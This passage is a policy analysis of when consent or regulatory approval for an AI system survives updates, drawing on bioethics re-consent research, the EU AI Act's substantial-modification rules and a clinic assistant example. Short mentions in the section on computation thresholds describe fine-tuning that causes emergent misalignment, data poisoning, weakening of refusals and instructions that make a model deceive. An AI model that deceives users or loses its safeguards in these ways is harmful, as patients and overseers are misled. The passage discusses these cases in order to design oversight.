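Re-consent means asking research participants for consent again because a use differs from what they agreed to. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) reviewed policy documents and academic literature to identify which changes should trigger it. The review found too little evidence for a systematic analysis, so its list of changes mostly reflects professional opinion, with some examples from practice.

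Researchers generally don't need to ask participants for consent again after a minor change to the study's written plan (its protocol) if the change creates no extra risk or concern for participants. Other changes may require new consent.

| Change to a study | Why researchers may need to ask again | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A new condition, unrelated to the original one | Participants agreed to help with something else | Whether research on cancer, diabetes and heart disease differs ethically if all of it fits the original aims |
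| Genetic tests in a study that had none | Genetic data can identify people and affect relatives who never agreed | Very little; most professionals in one survey would ask again |
| Whole genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA | The data are easier to trace to a person and may reveal unrelated health risks | Whether consent to similar genetic research already covers it |
| Wider sharing, such as an international database | People outside the study gain access | How well the database protects privacy |
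| A controversial topic, such as violent behavior | Some participants might refuse | Which topics are controversial |

Ethics boards have acted on some of these triggers. One US board required researchers in the long-running Adult Changes in Thought study to get new consent from participants before putting their data into a federal genetic database, a use the original consent did not cover.

Researchers may also skip re-consent when the effort of asking would be out of proportion to the risk. This exception doesn't depend on what people agreed to, so it could excuse a biobank that would have to trace 60,000 donors but not a small study making the same change. The clinic already exchanges messages with its patients, so it could rarely rely on this exception.

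Official guidance does little to settle where "minor" ends. Wallace and colleagues' survey of the rules, as they stood in 2015, found these instructions:

- **Canada's research councils** told researchers to inform participants of any changes that may affect them.
- **The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences** called for fresh consent after "material changes", and periodically in long studies.
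- **The US research protection office** suggested repeating or supplementing consent if the design or risks had changed, or if a substantial period had passed.
- **The OECD**, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wanted biobanks to have a review process for uses that the original consent did not anticipate.
- **The Council of Europe** recommended new consent when the scope of the research changes, but its recommendation was not binding.

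These instructions give no way to tell which changes are material, so only someone who already knows can follow them. National law mostly delegates the decision. US rules leave it to each institution's ethics board, while French and Italian law let an authority approve the change if researchers cannot ask participants.

Wallace and colleagues doubt that professionals can reliably identify the changes participants would care about. Commentators often call commercial use controversial, for example, but when one British study let participants or their families keep samples away from companies, very few did. Most people agree to new uses when researchers ask. They may agree because they have no objection to the use or because researchers took the trouble to ask, and the available studies cannot separate the two explanations.

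The list also describes changes by topic and method, which suits medical research better than AI agents. When the clinic's vendor replaces the model, the assistant keeps the same job and reads the same messages. A researcher going by topic might call the replacement a minor change to the protocol, even if the new model misses three times as many urgent messages.

### How participants decide

Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues (2017), in *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, put the question to participants themselves. They interviewed 24 members of Generation Scotland, a biobank with more than 30,000 volunteers, and described an imaginary biobank called Heart of Scotland. It had broad consent, public funding and anonymous data, and it studied only heart disease. The interviewers then proposed eight changes and asked whether each would need new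 consent:

- a company tests a potentially profitable screening method on the samples;
- researchers test an early screening method for dementia;
- researchers study how diet affects educational achievement;
- researchers check participants' data against police records, to see whether a family history of crime predicts the course of heart disease;
- researchers use the samples in work on human embryos;
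- the biobank gives approved groups abroad access to data and samples;
- the biobank starts telling people about health risks it finds, after promising no such feedback;
- the biobank starts studying cancer as well.

Participants reasoned in two ways, one of which was about boundaries. They compared the proposal with the bargain they believed they had made with the researchers, and wanted to be asked again if it broke that bargain. A proposal could break it by changing the character of the whole biobank (for example, by opening a public resource to companies) or by adding a single project that seemed unrelated to the original purpose.

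The other way participants reasoned was to consider whether the proposal could harm them, or look so bad to the public that it endangered the research as a whole. When they reasoned like this, the risk outweighed everything else. Seventeen of the 24 gave risk as their reason for wanting new consent to the police records study, but only four reasoned about risk in the diet study.

In those two scenarios, a rule about scope would predict people's answers poorly. The police records study was about heart disease, the biobank's own subject, while the diet study had no particular connection with it. If only research outside heart disease required new consent, the diet study would need it and the police study would not. Reversing the rule wouldn't work either, because one participant thought the police study should simply go ahead since the data would stay anonymous, and another thought the diet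 study was so different that researchers would need permission.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that participants didn't all agree on any scenario, and that none of them used only one kind of reasoning throughout. They therefore doubt that anyone can list in advance the categories of research that need re-consent, or sort participants into types. People could want a new request without opposing the research. Some had no worries about a company's involvement but still expected the biobank to ask, because the original consent had excluded companies.

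What people thought they had agreed to also differed from the form they had signed. Twenty-two of the 24 remembered few details of their consent to Generation Scotland, although they were sure the process had been proper. A reviewer who compares a change only with the form's wording may therefore miss what people understood the agreement to be.

The study is small, and its sample probably leans toward people who are happy to cooperate. The researchers invited 90 volunteers, including 37 who had refused an earlier request to send samples abroad. Of the 24 who took part, 13 said they remembered agreeing to that request, 11 did not remember it, and none recalled refusing. The participants were also volunteers helping medical research. The clinic's patients only want an answer from their clinic, so they may be less forgiving of a surprise.

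Both kinds of reasoning still transfer well. Suppose the June assistant starts using patients' messages to predict who will miss an appointment, and gives those patients the less popular times. This is arguably part of booking appointments, so a reviewer who considered only the boundary might allow it. But a patient who has written about her drinking would probably see a risk in it.

Participants wanted an oversight committee that included some of them to notice such cases. But they didn't generally expect the committee to consent for them, especially to research they considered risky. Most also wanted tiered consent at the start. For the clinic, this supports including a patient in the review of updates and letting her refer questions to the other patients.

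### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, in which what the provider planned matters more than what anyone remembers agreeing to. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, sets out the full definition of a substantial modification, the kind of change after which a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment. The definition combines three conditions:

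*S* = *U* and (*C* or *P*)

- *U*: the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- *C*: the change affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- *P*: the change modifies the intended purpose for which somebody assessed the system.

A modification is substantial (*S*) only if it is unplanned (*U*) and affects compliance (*C*), changes the system's purpose (*P*), or both. A planned change is therefore not substantial, however much it alters the system. An unplanned change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a menu, is also not substantial if it affects neither compliance nor purpose.

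Condition *C* is the hardest to apply. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system might now fail one of them. CERRE's wider reading also includes changes that make the system meet a requirement "to a different degree", such as retraining that alters its accuracy for some groups of people. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also points toward a wide reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance.

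The wide reading makes more sense in practice. A provider usually can't know whether an update has pushed the system below a requirement until it has tested the updated system. If reassessment were necessary only after a proven failure, the provider could avoid it by not testing. The drawback of the wide reading is that nearly every unplanned update to a language model could require reassessment, because nearly every update changes the model's accuracy for somebody.

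A manufacturer doing a full reassessment of a changed product need not repeat tests on features that the change doesn't affect, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. Under the guide, software updates also count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's rules on assessment, a company cannot avoid reassessment by keeping a modified system with its current users and not selling it to anyone new. Article 43(4) exempts certain changes in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. The provider must have determined the changes and their effects on performance at the time of the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's recital, the changes must also have been assessed at that time. This arrangement resembles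 the FDA's change plan.

The exemption fits software that retrains itself every night on new cases, but it fits the clinic's situation less well, because a system does not continue to learn when its vendor replaces one finished model with another. The vendor would have to argue from condition *U* that it had planned the replacement in the initial assessment.

Condition *U* gives providers a strong reason to make the initial assessment broad, and CERRE observes that its breadth is a strategic choice. If a sentence such as "the underlying model will change from time to time" made every later model count as foreseen, the assessment would work like blanket consent. A better reading is that a provider has foreseen a change only if it has also described the change's likely effects and set testable limits. The rule for learning systems already requires something close to this, and it would be odd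 to set looser requirements for replacing an entire model than for retraining one.

### A hiring system and its four variants

CERRE applies the definition to a hypothetical retailer that buys software for screening job applications. The vendor has had the software assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if nobody anticipated them in the initial assessment. The retailer would then become the system's provider and take on the vendor's legal duties.

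This case is easy because the purpose, the data and the functions all change together. CERRE also describes four variants in which only one thing changes, and leaves the answers open.

Suppose first that the retailer uses the software for all its job openings. Everyone it ranks is still an outside applicant, and the general purpose is still recruitment. But the assessment covered a particular set of skills for entry-level jobs, so the assessed purpose has changed under the wording of condition *P*. CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a purpose grows within a single category of use, so the retailer could dispute this, but nobody has measured how well the software ranks applicants for other jobs, such as accountants.

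The personnel department might instead retrain the software regularly on the past twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but performance may shift between demographic groups. Whether this needs fresh approval depends on what the vendor planned. Suppose its documentation allows yearly retraining as long as equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist at rates no more than three percentage points apart. Retraining that leaves a gap of two points is then a planned change, while a gap of five points puts it outside the plan, even though the department followed the same steps.

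In another variant, the department uses the vendor's controls to change the weights the software gives to different qualities and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, so a fingerprint that left out the settings would not change. Yet giving more weight to unbroken employment could lower the ranking of everyone who took time off to raise a child. The vendor clearly expected customers to use the controls, but it may have tested only a few of the possible settings. It would be safest for the vendor to lock the controls to the range it has tested.

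Finally, the vendor may replace the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version that significantly changes its accuracy. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the replacement satisfies the wide reading of condition *C*, and whether it needs fresh approval depends on whether the vendor planned it. The model can also change without any decision by the vendor. When Google redirected requests for one Gemini model to a newer one in October, any hiring software built on the older model changed too.

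The provider answers all these questions first. Under Article 43, providers of hiring software assess their own systems, with no outside body involved. The company that wants to release an update therefore judges whether it had planned that update. An official may not review that judgment until something goes wrong.

### Four linked hospital systems

CERRE's second case shows how every update can pass while patients become less safe. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own assessment:

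- **System A** estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- **System B** recommends doses of anesthetic, with more caution for patients whom A has rated as high-risk.
- **System C** watches for patients who deteriorate after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for patients in A's high-risk class and later for those in the low-risk class, to limit false alarms.
- **System D** helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

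A's vendor recalibrates A on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned the update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores based on a different population from the one their vendors used in testing.

Suppose the old version of A rated too many elderly patients as high-risk. It would have put an 80-year-old in the high-risk class, and C would have raised the alarm at the first small change in her breathing. The new version is more accurate and correctly puts her in a lower class. C has not been modified, but it now waits for a larger change, because its vendor chose the alarm levels when the lower class contained mostly younger and stronger patients. A nurse may reach her later, and D may treat her bed as free sooner.

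The definition refers to a change to an AI system, and no single system here has undergone a substantial modification. It is also unclear who should have noticed the problem. A's vendor may not know which other products use its scores, and C's vendor may not know that A has changed. CERRE notes that the Act largely does not specify how companies along such a chain should tell one another about modifications. The hospital connected the four systems, so it is in the best position to test them together, even if the law doesn't clearly require it to.

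A grantor can deal with this by listing the outside systems that an authorized system depends on and treating a change in any of them as a reason to test. For example, if the clinic's assistant relied on another company's software to translate patients' messages, an update to that software could affect which messages the assistant recognized as urgent.

### Small changes, and systems with no assessment

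The definition also applies to one change at a time, so a long series of small updates could escape it. CERRE suggests that EU officials consider a periodic check on whether many minor updates have together become a substantial modification. This is the same remedy as comparing the tenth update with the January assistant, and it deserves stronger support than CERRE gives it. CERRE presents it as an option to weigh against the burden on companies, and recommends that routine updates normally need no reassessment.

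Several of CERRE's corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE states that they are not responsible for its contents. The hiring and hospital cases are useful regardless of who funded them, but the recommendation about routine updates needs more caution because it would save money for companies that update their products often.

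Most general-purpose assistants have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare a changed one with. The Act has a separate rule for them. Anyone who adapts a system that is not high-risk to a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This rule clearly covers a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot.

Opinions differ about less deliberate uses. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the operations researcher Matthias Holweg think a personnel department would become a provider as soon as it used ChatGPT for a first screening of a few candidates, even if people checked the results (*The regulation of fine-tuning*). CERRE is less certain about staff who still rank candidates themselves but have the chatbot summarize or compare the applications. It is also unsure how the rule applies to an agent that starts doing a high-risk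 task while pursuing a broader goal, when nobody has decided to use it that way.

The clinic should worry about that last case. If its assistant gradually starts to rank patients by urgency, it may need official approval, even without a decision by the clinic or an update from the vendor.

### What the Commission has published, and when the rules apply

The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. In June, CERRE described them as still to come. The Commission released related draft guidelines on May 19, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) says that draft covers only whether a system is high-risk.

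Until the guidelines appear, providers can borrow from neighboring fields. EU guidance on medical devices lists software changes that do and don't count as significant, and includes a flowchart. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance on that law. Under an earlier draft, whose method CERRE recommends, manufacturers were to consider whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The same questions would work for an AI update if "attack" were replaced with "error".

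The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change Article 43(4).

| Kind of system | Date when the main high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
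| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their designs later undergo "significant changes". The regulation does not define this term, which is a separate test from substantial modification. According to the regulation's preamble, a company may even sell further copies of an older system without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

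The exemption spares companies from reassessing products that haven't changed, but it also gives them a reason to sell a first copy before the deadline and then describe every later change as insignificant. For a hospital or an employer, the fact that an older system is legally on the market will therefore be weak evidence that anyone has checked it against the Act.

### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

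The EU has a numerical test for one kind of change, the further training of a general-purpose model by someone other than the company that made it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. These duties are already enforceable. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

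A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

*K*(modification) > ⅓ × *K*(original)

If modifying a model takes more than a third as many arithmetic operations as its original training, the company that modified it counts as a provider. Its duties cover only the modification, so it can add to the original documentation instead of recreating it.

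Very few companies will reach this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training computation is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a model that was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The staff's past replies contain 2 million tokens, and the clinic trains the model on them five times, for a total of 10 million. This takes one-millionth of the original computation. To reach the threshold, the clinic would need more than 300,000 times as much text.

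When the company that made a model trains it further, however, the guidelines count the result as the same model. By that standard, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 and the version it replaced were one model.

This makes sense for deciding who is responsible, since OpenAI answered for both versions. It fits the view that the clinic's manager was relying on a company when she approved the assistant. But it doesn't help her decide whether to keep relying on the assistant, because a model can legally remain the same while its behavior changes completely. A vendor that cites the guidelines to show that an update is "the same model" doesn't tell her anything about the update's effects.

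### Why little computation can matter, and a mixed test

Hacker and Holweg object that the amount of computation poorly predicts how much a model's behavior changes. They cite the emergent misalignment that appeared in GPT-4o after training on a few thousand examples of flawed code. An attacker can also do great damage with a small amount of poisoned training data. The threshold misses changes that involve no training, such as adding a document search, a filter or new standing instructions.

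The paper considers two simple alternatives. Regulators could treat all fine-tuning as potentially substantial until testing shows that the risks are materially unchanged. This fits the purpose of the Act but would be expensive for small companies. Or they could treat small modifications as harmless by default and rely on the threshold. This is cheap and predictable but misses dangerous cases.

Hacker and Holweg prefer a mixed test, which they call compute and consequence scanning. A company would become a provider if its modification passes the one-third threshold, or if a technically informed review finds that the modification creates major risks. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank each by how severe, how frequent and how easy to detect it would be.

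They apply the test to a range of cases:

| Modification | Result under the mixed test |
|---|---|
| A search of ordinary company documents | Not substantial |
| A search of a nuclear oversight agency's documents | Probably substantial |
| Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Usually not substantial |
| Fine-tuning on news reports, after which the model falsely accuses a named person of a crime | Substantial, even with little computation |
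| New instructions that tell the model to deceive people | Substantial, with no training at all |
| A search of outdated repair manuals, which leads to injuries | Not substantial; ordinary liability law deals with the harm |

The last case shows the limits of a test for who counts as a model's provider. An error in a repair manual could kill a worker, but a model provider's duties would do little to correct a fault in the documents. A factory manager who approved the repair assistant should certainly review her approval after learning that the assistant uses old manuals, whoever the provider is.

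The mixed test improves on the threshold but doesn't deal well with the findings that inspired it. Reviewers who consider a change's consequences can find only the risks that an informed person would expect. Someone who read the flawed code examples would expect the model to write more flawed code, and might stop the project for that reason, but would hardly expect malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Risks are even harder to foresee when the training data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with everyday examples that contained little to alarm a reviewer.

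Catching such effects requires testing the model's behavior. Hacker and Holweg recommend this elsewhere in their proposal, with the original developer testing the base model in general conditions and the company that modifies it testing the result in its own setting. They also advise keeping a copy of the base model to determine whether a fault came from the original or the modification. Using those tests to decide whether a change is substantial would make the mixed test much stronger, but would also reduce its cost advantage over the risk-based approach they reject.

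They are less clear about changes that improve some things and worsen others. They would call a modification substantial if it substantially increases any one relevant risk. But they would call it insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, as long as the improvements matter most for the system's purpose. These statements conflict when that one risk increases substantially. Suppose fine-tuning makes the clinic's assistant more accurate, more polite and less likely to reveal private information, but doubles the share of urgent messages it misses. The clinic should follow the stricter statement, because greater politeness doesn't offset the harm to a patient whose heart attack is missed.

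The table compares the tests by what decides each answer and what each can miss.

| Test | What decides the answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-consent triggers | Changes in topic, method, data sharing or risk | Different behavior in a system that still does the same job |
| Participants' own reasoning | Whether the change breaks the bargain they remember or could cause harm | Changes that nobody tells them about |
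| Substantial modification | Whether the provider planned the change and, if not, whether it affects compliance or purpose | Many small updates; harm that arises between linked systems; systems with no initial assessment |
| Exemption for learning systems in Article 43(4) | Whether the provider determined and documented the change in advance | Harm from a planned change with loose limits |
| Significant design change, for older systems | Whether the design has changed since the rules began to apply | Drift caused by memory or new surroundings |
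| One-third threshold | How much computation another company's modification used | Small amounts of training with large effects; new tools, instructions and memory; the original provider's own updates |
| Compute and consequence scanning | Computation, plus the major risks that an informed reviewer can foresee | Unexpected effects of harmless-looking data, unless someone also tests the model |

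## Proposed criteria for re-authorization, applied to six changes

The existing tests leave gaps that matter at the clinic. A planned update that turns out badly can fall outside the EU's definition of a substantial modification, and re-consent rules based on the topic of research don't cover a new model that does the same job less well. The six criteria proposed below combine parts of those tests with the effect ceiling and the comparison with the baseline. No regulator or standards body has adopted them. An authorization carries over to a changed system only if all six hold.

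| Criterion | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The system has the same purpose and affects the same groups of people. |
| Ceiling | The system can do nothing beyond the effect ceiling. |
| Notice | Somebody told the grantor, before she decided, to expect this kind of change. |
| Behavior | The system stays within the stated margins of the authorized baseline, overall, for severe errors and for the worst-affected group. |
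| Safeguards | The safeguards that the grantor relied on still work. |
| New facts | Nobody has learned anything that would probably have changed the grantor's decision. |

A good result on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. If a new model is more accurate but can spend more than the manager allowed, the manager still hasn't authorized the extra spending. The clinic has to check the criteria separately for each grantor, because the manager and the patients agreed to different things. If nobody can find out whether a criterion holds, the clinic should treat it as failed, because otherwise a vendor could preserve an authorization by withholding its test results.

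As a backstop, the authorization ends on its expiry date even if all six criteria seem to hold, so a change that everyone overlooked can't continue indefinitely.

### What consent covers

In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill describe consent as a way of waiving particular rights and obligations under controlled conditions. In a later chapter, *The Scope of Consent*, Neil Manson adds that the person keeps these rights and only makes an exception for certain people to do certain things. A patient who agrees to ear surgery has not agreed to leg surgery, and a parent can permit treatment for her own child but not for anyone else's.

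Similarly, a patient who lets the clinic's assistant read her messages so it can answer them can still object to any other use of them. She also cannot agree on behalf of patients at a second clinic that starts using the same assistant. These limits are the reason for the purpose and ceiling criteria.

Consent can still cover things that nobody has specified. A shopkeeper asked for five red apples may choose which five, but may not bring green ones. In the same way, Manson argues, a biobank donor can permit research that nobody has thought of yet without permitting the biobank to pass her data to the police or an insurer. The notice criterion follows this reasoning. Patients who know that the vendor will replace the model needn't approve each replacement, but they couldn't learn from a vague promise of "improvements" that the clinic might train a model on their letters.

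Deciding which details of a change matter is harder. Manson imagines a patient who agrees to a blood test without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. Her consent still covers the test, because the technician needs her permission to puncture her skin but doesn't need anyone's permission to use a Scottish object. A model's version number is usually irrelevant in the same way. But the patient can make the syringe's origin matter by explaining that she has a phobia of Scottish things and refusing that syringe. Similarly, the manager sets a condition when she writes that a new model may miss no more than 8 of 200 urgent messages. A model that misses 9 is then outside what she agreed to, even if another clinic would accept it.

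Philosophers disagree about a patient who has the phobia but keeps quiet when she could easily have mentioned it. Some think the technician wrongs her, though blamelessly, because consent depends on what she had in mind. Others think he doesn't wrong her, because consent depends on what she communicated.

*The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) argues that the scope of a person's consent depends on the evidence about how to interpret it. Woodard's review of the book gives the example of a host who tells a friend to bring his dog, thinking he has a golden retriever when he has a Labrador. The invitation covers the Labrador because its public meaning matters more than the dog she had in mind. The evidence also includes anything the friend has a duty to find out, and he needs better evidence when a misunderstanding would do more damage. On this view, the clinic can't rely on a generous reading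 of its form when it could have messaged the patients to ask.

Woodard objects that Dougherty's principle is very demanding and gives little guidance in real disputes, since the two sides will often disagree about which interpretation is reasonable. That is a good reason to write down the permitted changes and margins in advance, so that the manager and the vendor have evidence both must accept and a reviewer has fewer ambiguous cases to settle.

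Official approval needs a slightly different justification. A patient may refuse for any reason or none, but Manson points out that an official who grants building permits must apply the criteria for new homes. For a regulator, then, a new fact matters if it would have changed the correct decision under the rules, regardless of the preferences of the official who signed the approval.

### When an unknown fact matters

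People never know everything about what they are agreeing to, so not every unwelcome discovery can cancel consent. In the earlier article *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty argues that deception about a "deal breaker", a fact that would have made the person refuse, prevents valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree about deception but think his explanation would invalidate consent in too many other cases. They discuss Dougherty's example of Courtney, who lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known.

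If any hidden deal breaker invalidated consent, Courtney's would be invalid even though nobody had misled her. People would have to search exhaustively for facts that others might dislike, and anyone who regretted a decision could conclude that she had never consented. For Bromwich and Millum, the validity of consent depends on what the other party knows. Someone who conceals a fact that she has reason to think would be decisive takes control of the other person's decision. Candace knew no more than Courtney did, so Courtney's consent was valid.

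This distinction matters when somebody finds a flaw in the clinic's assistant. If the vendor knew about a decisive flaw in January and hid it from the manager, her authorization was invalid from the start. If nobody knew, the authorization was valid, and the clinic did nothing wrong by relying on it. But once the clinic learns of the flaw, patients need to know about it too, so they can decide whether to withdraw. Keeping quiet would let the clinic control that decision. This extends Bromwich and Millum's argument from a single decision to a permission that continues for months. Research practice already works this way. *What do international ethics guidelines say*, a review of research guidelines, includes a duty to renew consent promptly when new information may affect participants' willingness to take part.

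A known risk that comes true is not a new fact. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa, 2021) discusses the philosopher Hallie Liberto's example of a woman who has sex knowing that there is a small chance of pregnancy. She becomes pregnant and would have refused if she had known this would happen, but she still consented because she accepted the risk. Similarly, if the clinic told patients that the assistant sometimes books the wrong time, a wrong booking is not new information. It would be new information if patients discovered that wrong bookings happen ten times as often as the clinic said.

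Tilton and Ichikawa also distinguish whether an agreement is valid from what it covers. Someone who agrees to sex with a condom has not agreed to sex without one, even if she later finds she doesn't mind. The clinic therefore can't meet the notice criterion by arguing that most patients would have accepted an unannounced change.

The safeguards criterion also depends on what the grantor knew when she accepted the risk. In *Security and privacy requirements for a multi-institutional cancer research data grid*, an interview study, the director of a regulatory affairs office said that a major security breach might oblige researchers to seek consent again, because the risks of taking part would have changed. The manager accepted an imperfect assistant because a gateway limited its payments, so removing the gateway exposes her to a risk she never accepted.

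Consent can also lapse with time. Manson imagines someone who agrees to a kiss from a person who then leaves and returns twenty years later. Although neither of them set a deadline, the earlier agreement is hardly enough to show that the kiss is still permitted. No formula determines how long a permission lasts, so the authorization should state an expiry date.

### What to do when a criterion fails

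Besides asking the grantor, the clinic can refer the question to an independent reviewer, reduce what the assistant may do, or suspend it.

| Failed criterion | Immediate step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Switch off the new use | Ask every grantor whose agreement it goes beyond |
| Ceiling | Cut the system back to the ceiling, or suspend it if that is impossible | Ask only if someone wants a higher ceiling |
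| Notice | Hold the change back, or suspend the work it affects | Refer unclear wording to the reviewer; ask the grantor if the change is plainly outside it |
| Behavior | Take the affected task or group away from the system, or restore the earlier version | Test again; ask only if someone wants a looser margin |
| Safeguards | Suspend the work that depended on the safeguard | Resume after repairing and testing it |
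| New facts | Suspend the affected work if serious harm is possible; otherwise reduce authority | Have the reviewer judge whether the fact would probably have mattered, and ask the grantor if so |
| Expiry date has passed | Stop | Ask |

Reducing a system's authority often solves the problem without a new request. During a market disruption, for example, the owner of Shajari's trading agent could limit it to recommending trades. Shajari also recommends rechecking only the evidence that a change could have undermined. A fault in the appointment calendar is no reason to repeat the payment tests unless the calendar and payment systems share software.

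The reviewer may interpret the grantor's words but may not extend the authorization beyond them. If the patients' form provides for notice of "new models", she can decide whether a heavily retrained model counts as new, but not that patients would also be happy to have the assistant read their laboratory results.

Restoring an earlier version can introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that judge whether a document answers a search. Llama 3.1 made errors on 6.7% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right, but switching back to Llama 3 introduced errors in 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. If patients have used a new model for months, the clinic should test the old one before bringing it back.

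### The six changes in outline

Suppose the manager signed the one-page authorization in January. The patients signed a form that explains the assistant's job, promises notice of new models, names an outside reviewer and expires after two years. It also has a separate box for fine-tuning. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Change | What fails | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| A security patch | Nothing, once the manager has added patches to her list | Tests the patch and carries on |
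| A new model that is better on average but worse in Spanish | Behavior | Uses it for English messages only |
| Fine-tuning on the clinic's letters | Notice | Asks the manager, and leaves out letters to patients who haven't agreed |
| Six months of memory | Notice and behavior | Removes the harmful notes and tests again |
| A tool that sends money abroad | Ceiling, notice and safeguards | Switches off the tool |
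| A serious flaw in an unchanged system | New facts | Suspends replies and tells the grantors |

### A security patch

In March, the vendor patches a security hole in the software that passes invoices to the payment gateway. The manager's page permits reworded instructions, notes about contact preferences and new models from the same vendor. It doesn't mention patches, so a literal reading would suspend the assistant. This is a drafting mistake, because it discourages the clinic from fixing a known weakness. The manager should also permit security patches from the same vendor that introduce no new functions. She should accept notice on the day of installation, since a two-week wait would leave the hole open.

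The patch affects a safeguard, so the clinic submits 100 test invoices, including one for $2,000 and several split orders. The gateway stops every payment that breaks the limits. The assistant sends 195 of 200 urgent test messages to a nurse, down from 196 in January but above the minimum of 192. The clinic finds no sign in the results that the vendor changed anything else.

The clinic has also learned that the hole existed in January. The vendor should disclose whether anyone used it. If the payment records show nothing unusual, learning about a repaired hole probably wouldn't have changed the manager's decision. With patches on her list, all six criteria hold, and the clinic has no reason to contact patients.

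### A new model that is worse for some patients

In June, the vendor replaces the model after giving the promised notice. The clinic tests both versions on 1,000 urgent messages.

| Urgent test messages | Missed by the January model | Missed by the June model |
|---|---|---|
| 800 in English | 16 (2%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| 200 in Spanish | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| All 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 16 (1.6%) |

The June model is better overall, but it misses three times as many urgent messages in Spanish. The manager accepts a rise in missed urgent messages of no more than two percentage points, and the rise in Spanish is four. Her January page set that margin only for urgent messages as a whole, so the June model would have passed under it. The behavior criterion requires her to apply the margin to each language.

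Updates do sometimes damage answers that were right before. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such cases negative flips and measure them as a share of the old model's correct answers:

NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right]

At the clinic, this rate could be high for Spanish messages even if overall accuracy improved. In the study of search judgments, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 with one set of instructions, but misjudged 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

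The evidence on language is less direct. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in English and Chinese, found that one medical model oversimplified so severely that it left out important information in 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones. For another, the figures were 7% and 9%. A clinic that replaced one model with the other could change whether Chinese-speaking or English-speaking patients got the worse answers.

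Patients who write in imperfect English may also need their own group. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 models requests that differed in fluency but not in meaning, and the less fluent requests got lower-quality responses. Those were writing tasks scored mostly by another model, so they don't show how a medical assistant would perform. But *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites evidence that medical errors are more likely to cause physical harm when the patient has limited English.

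The June model misses four fewer urgent messages in total than the January model, but the clinic can do better by using the June model for English and the January model for Spanish. That combination would miss 8 urgent messages in the test. Sheng and Lu suggest a similar fallback to the old model for risky requests. They found no single warning sign that identified those requests for every task and update, but the clinic can easily detect Spanish.

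When the vendor retires the January model, a nurse who reads Spanish should take over those messages. The clinic should also tell Spanish-speaking patients what it found. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* (Wong and Hsu, 2026) would require researchers to make the same disclosure when an AI system in a children's trial performs worse for one group, and to let members of that group withdraw.

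### Fine-tuning on the clinic's letters

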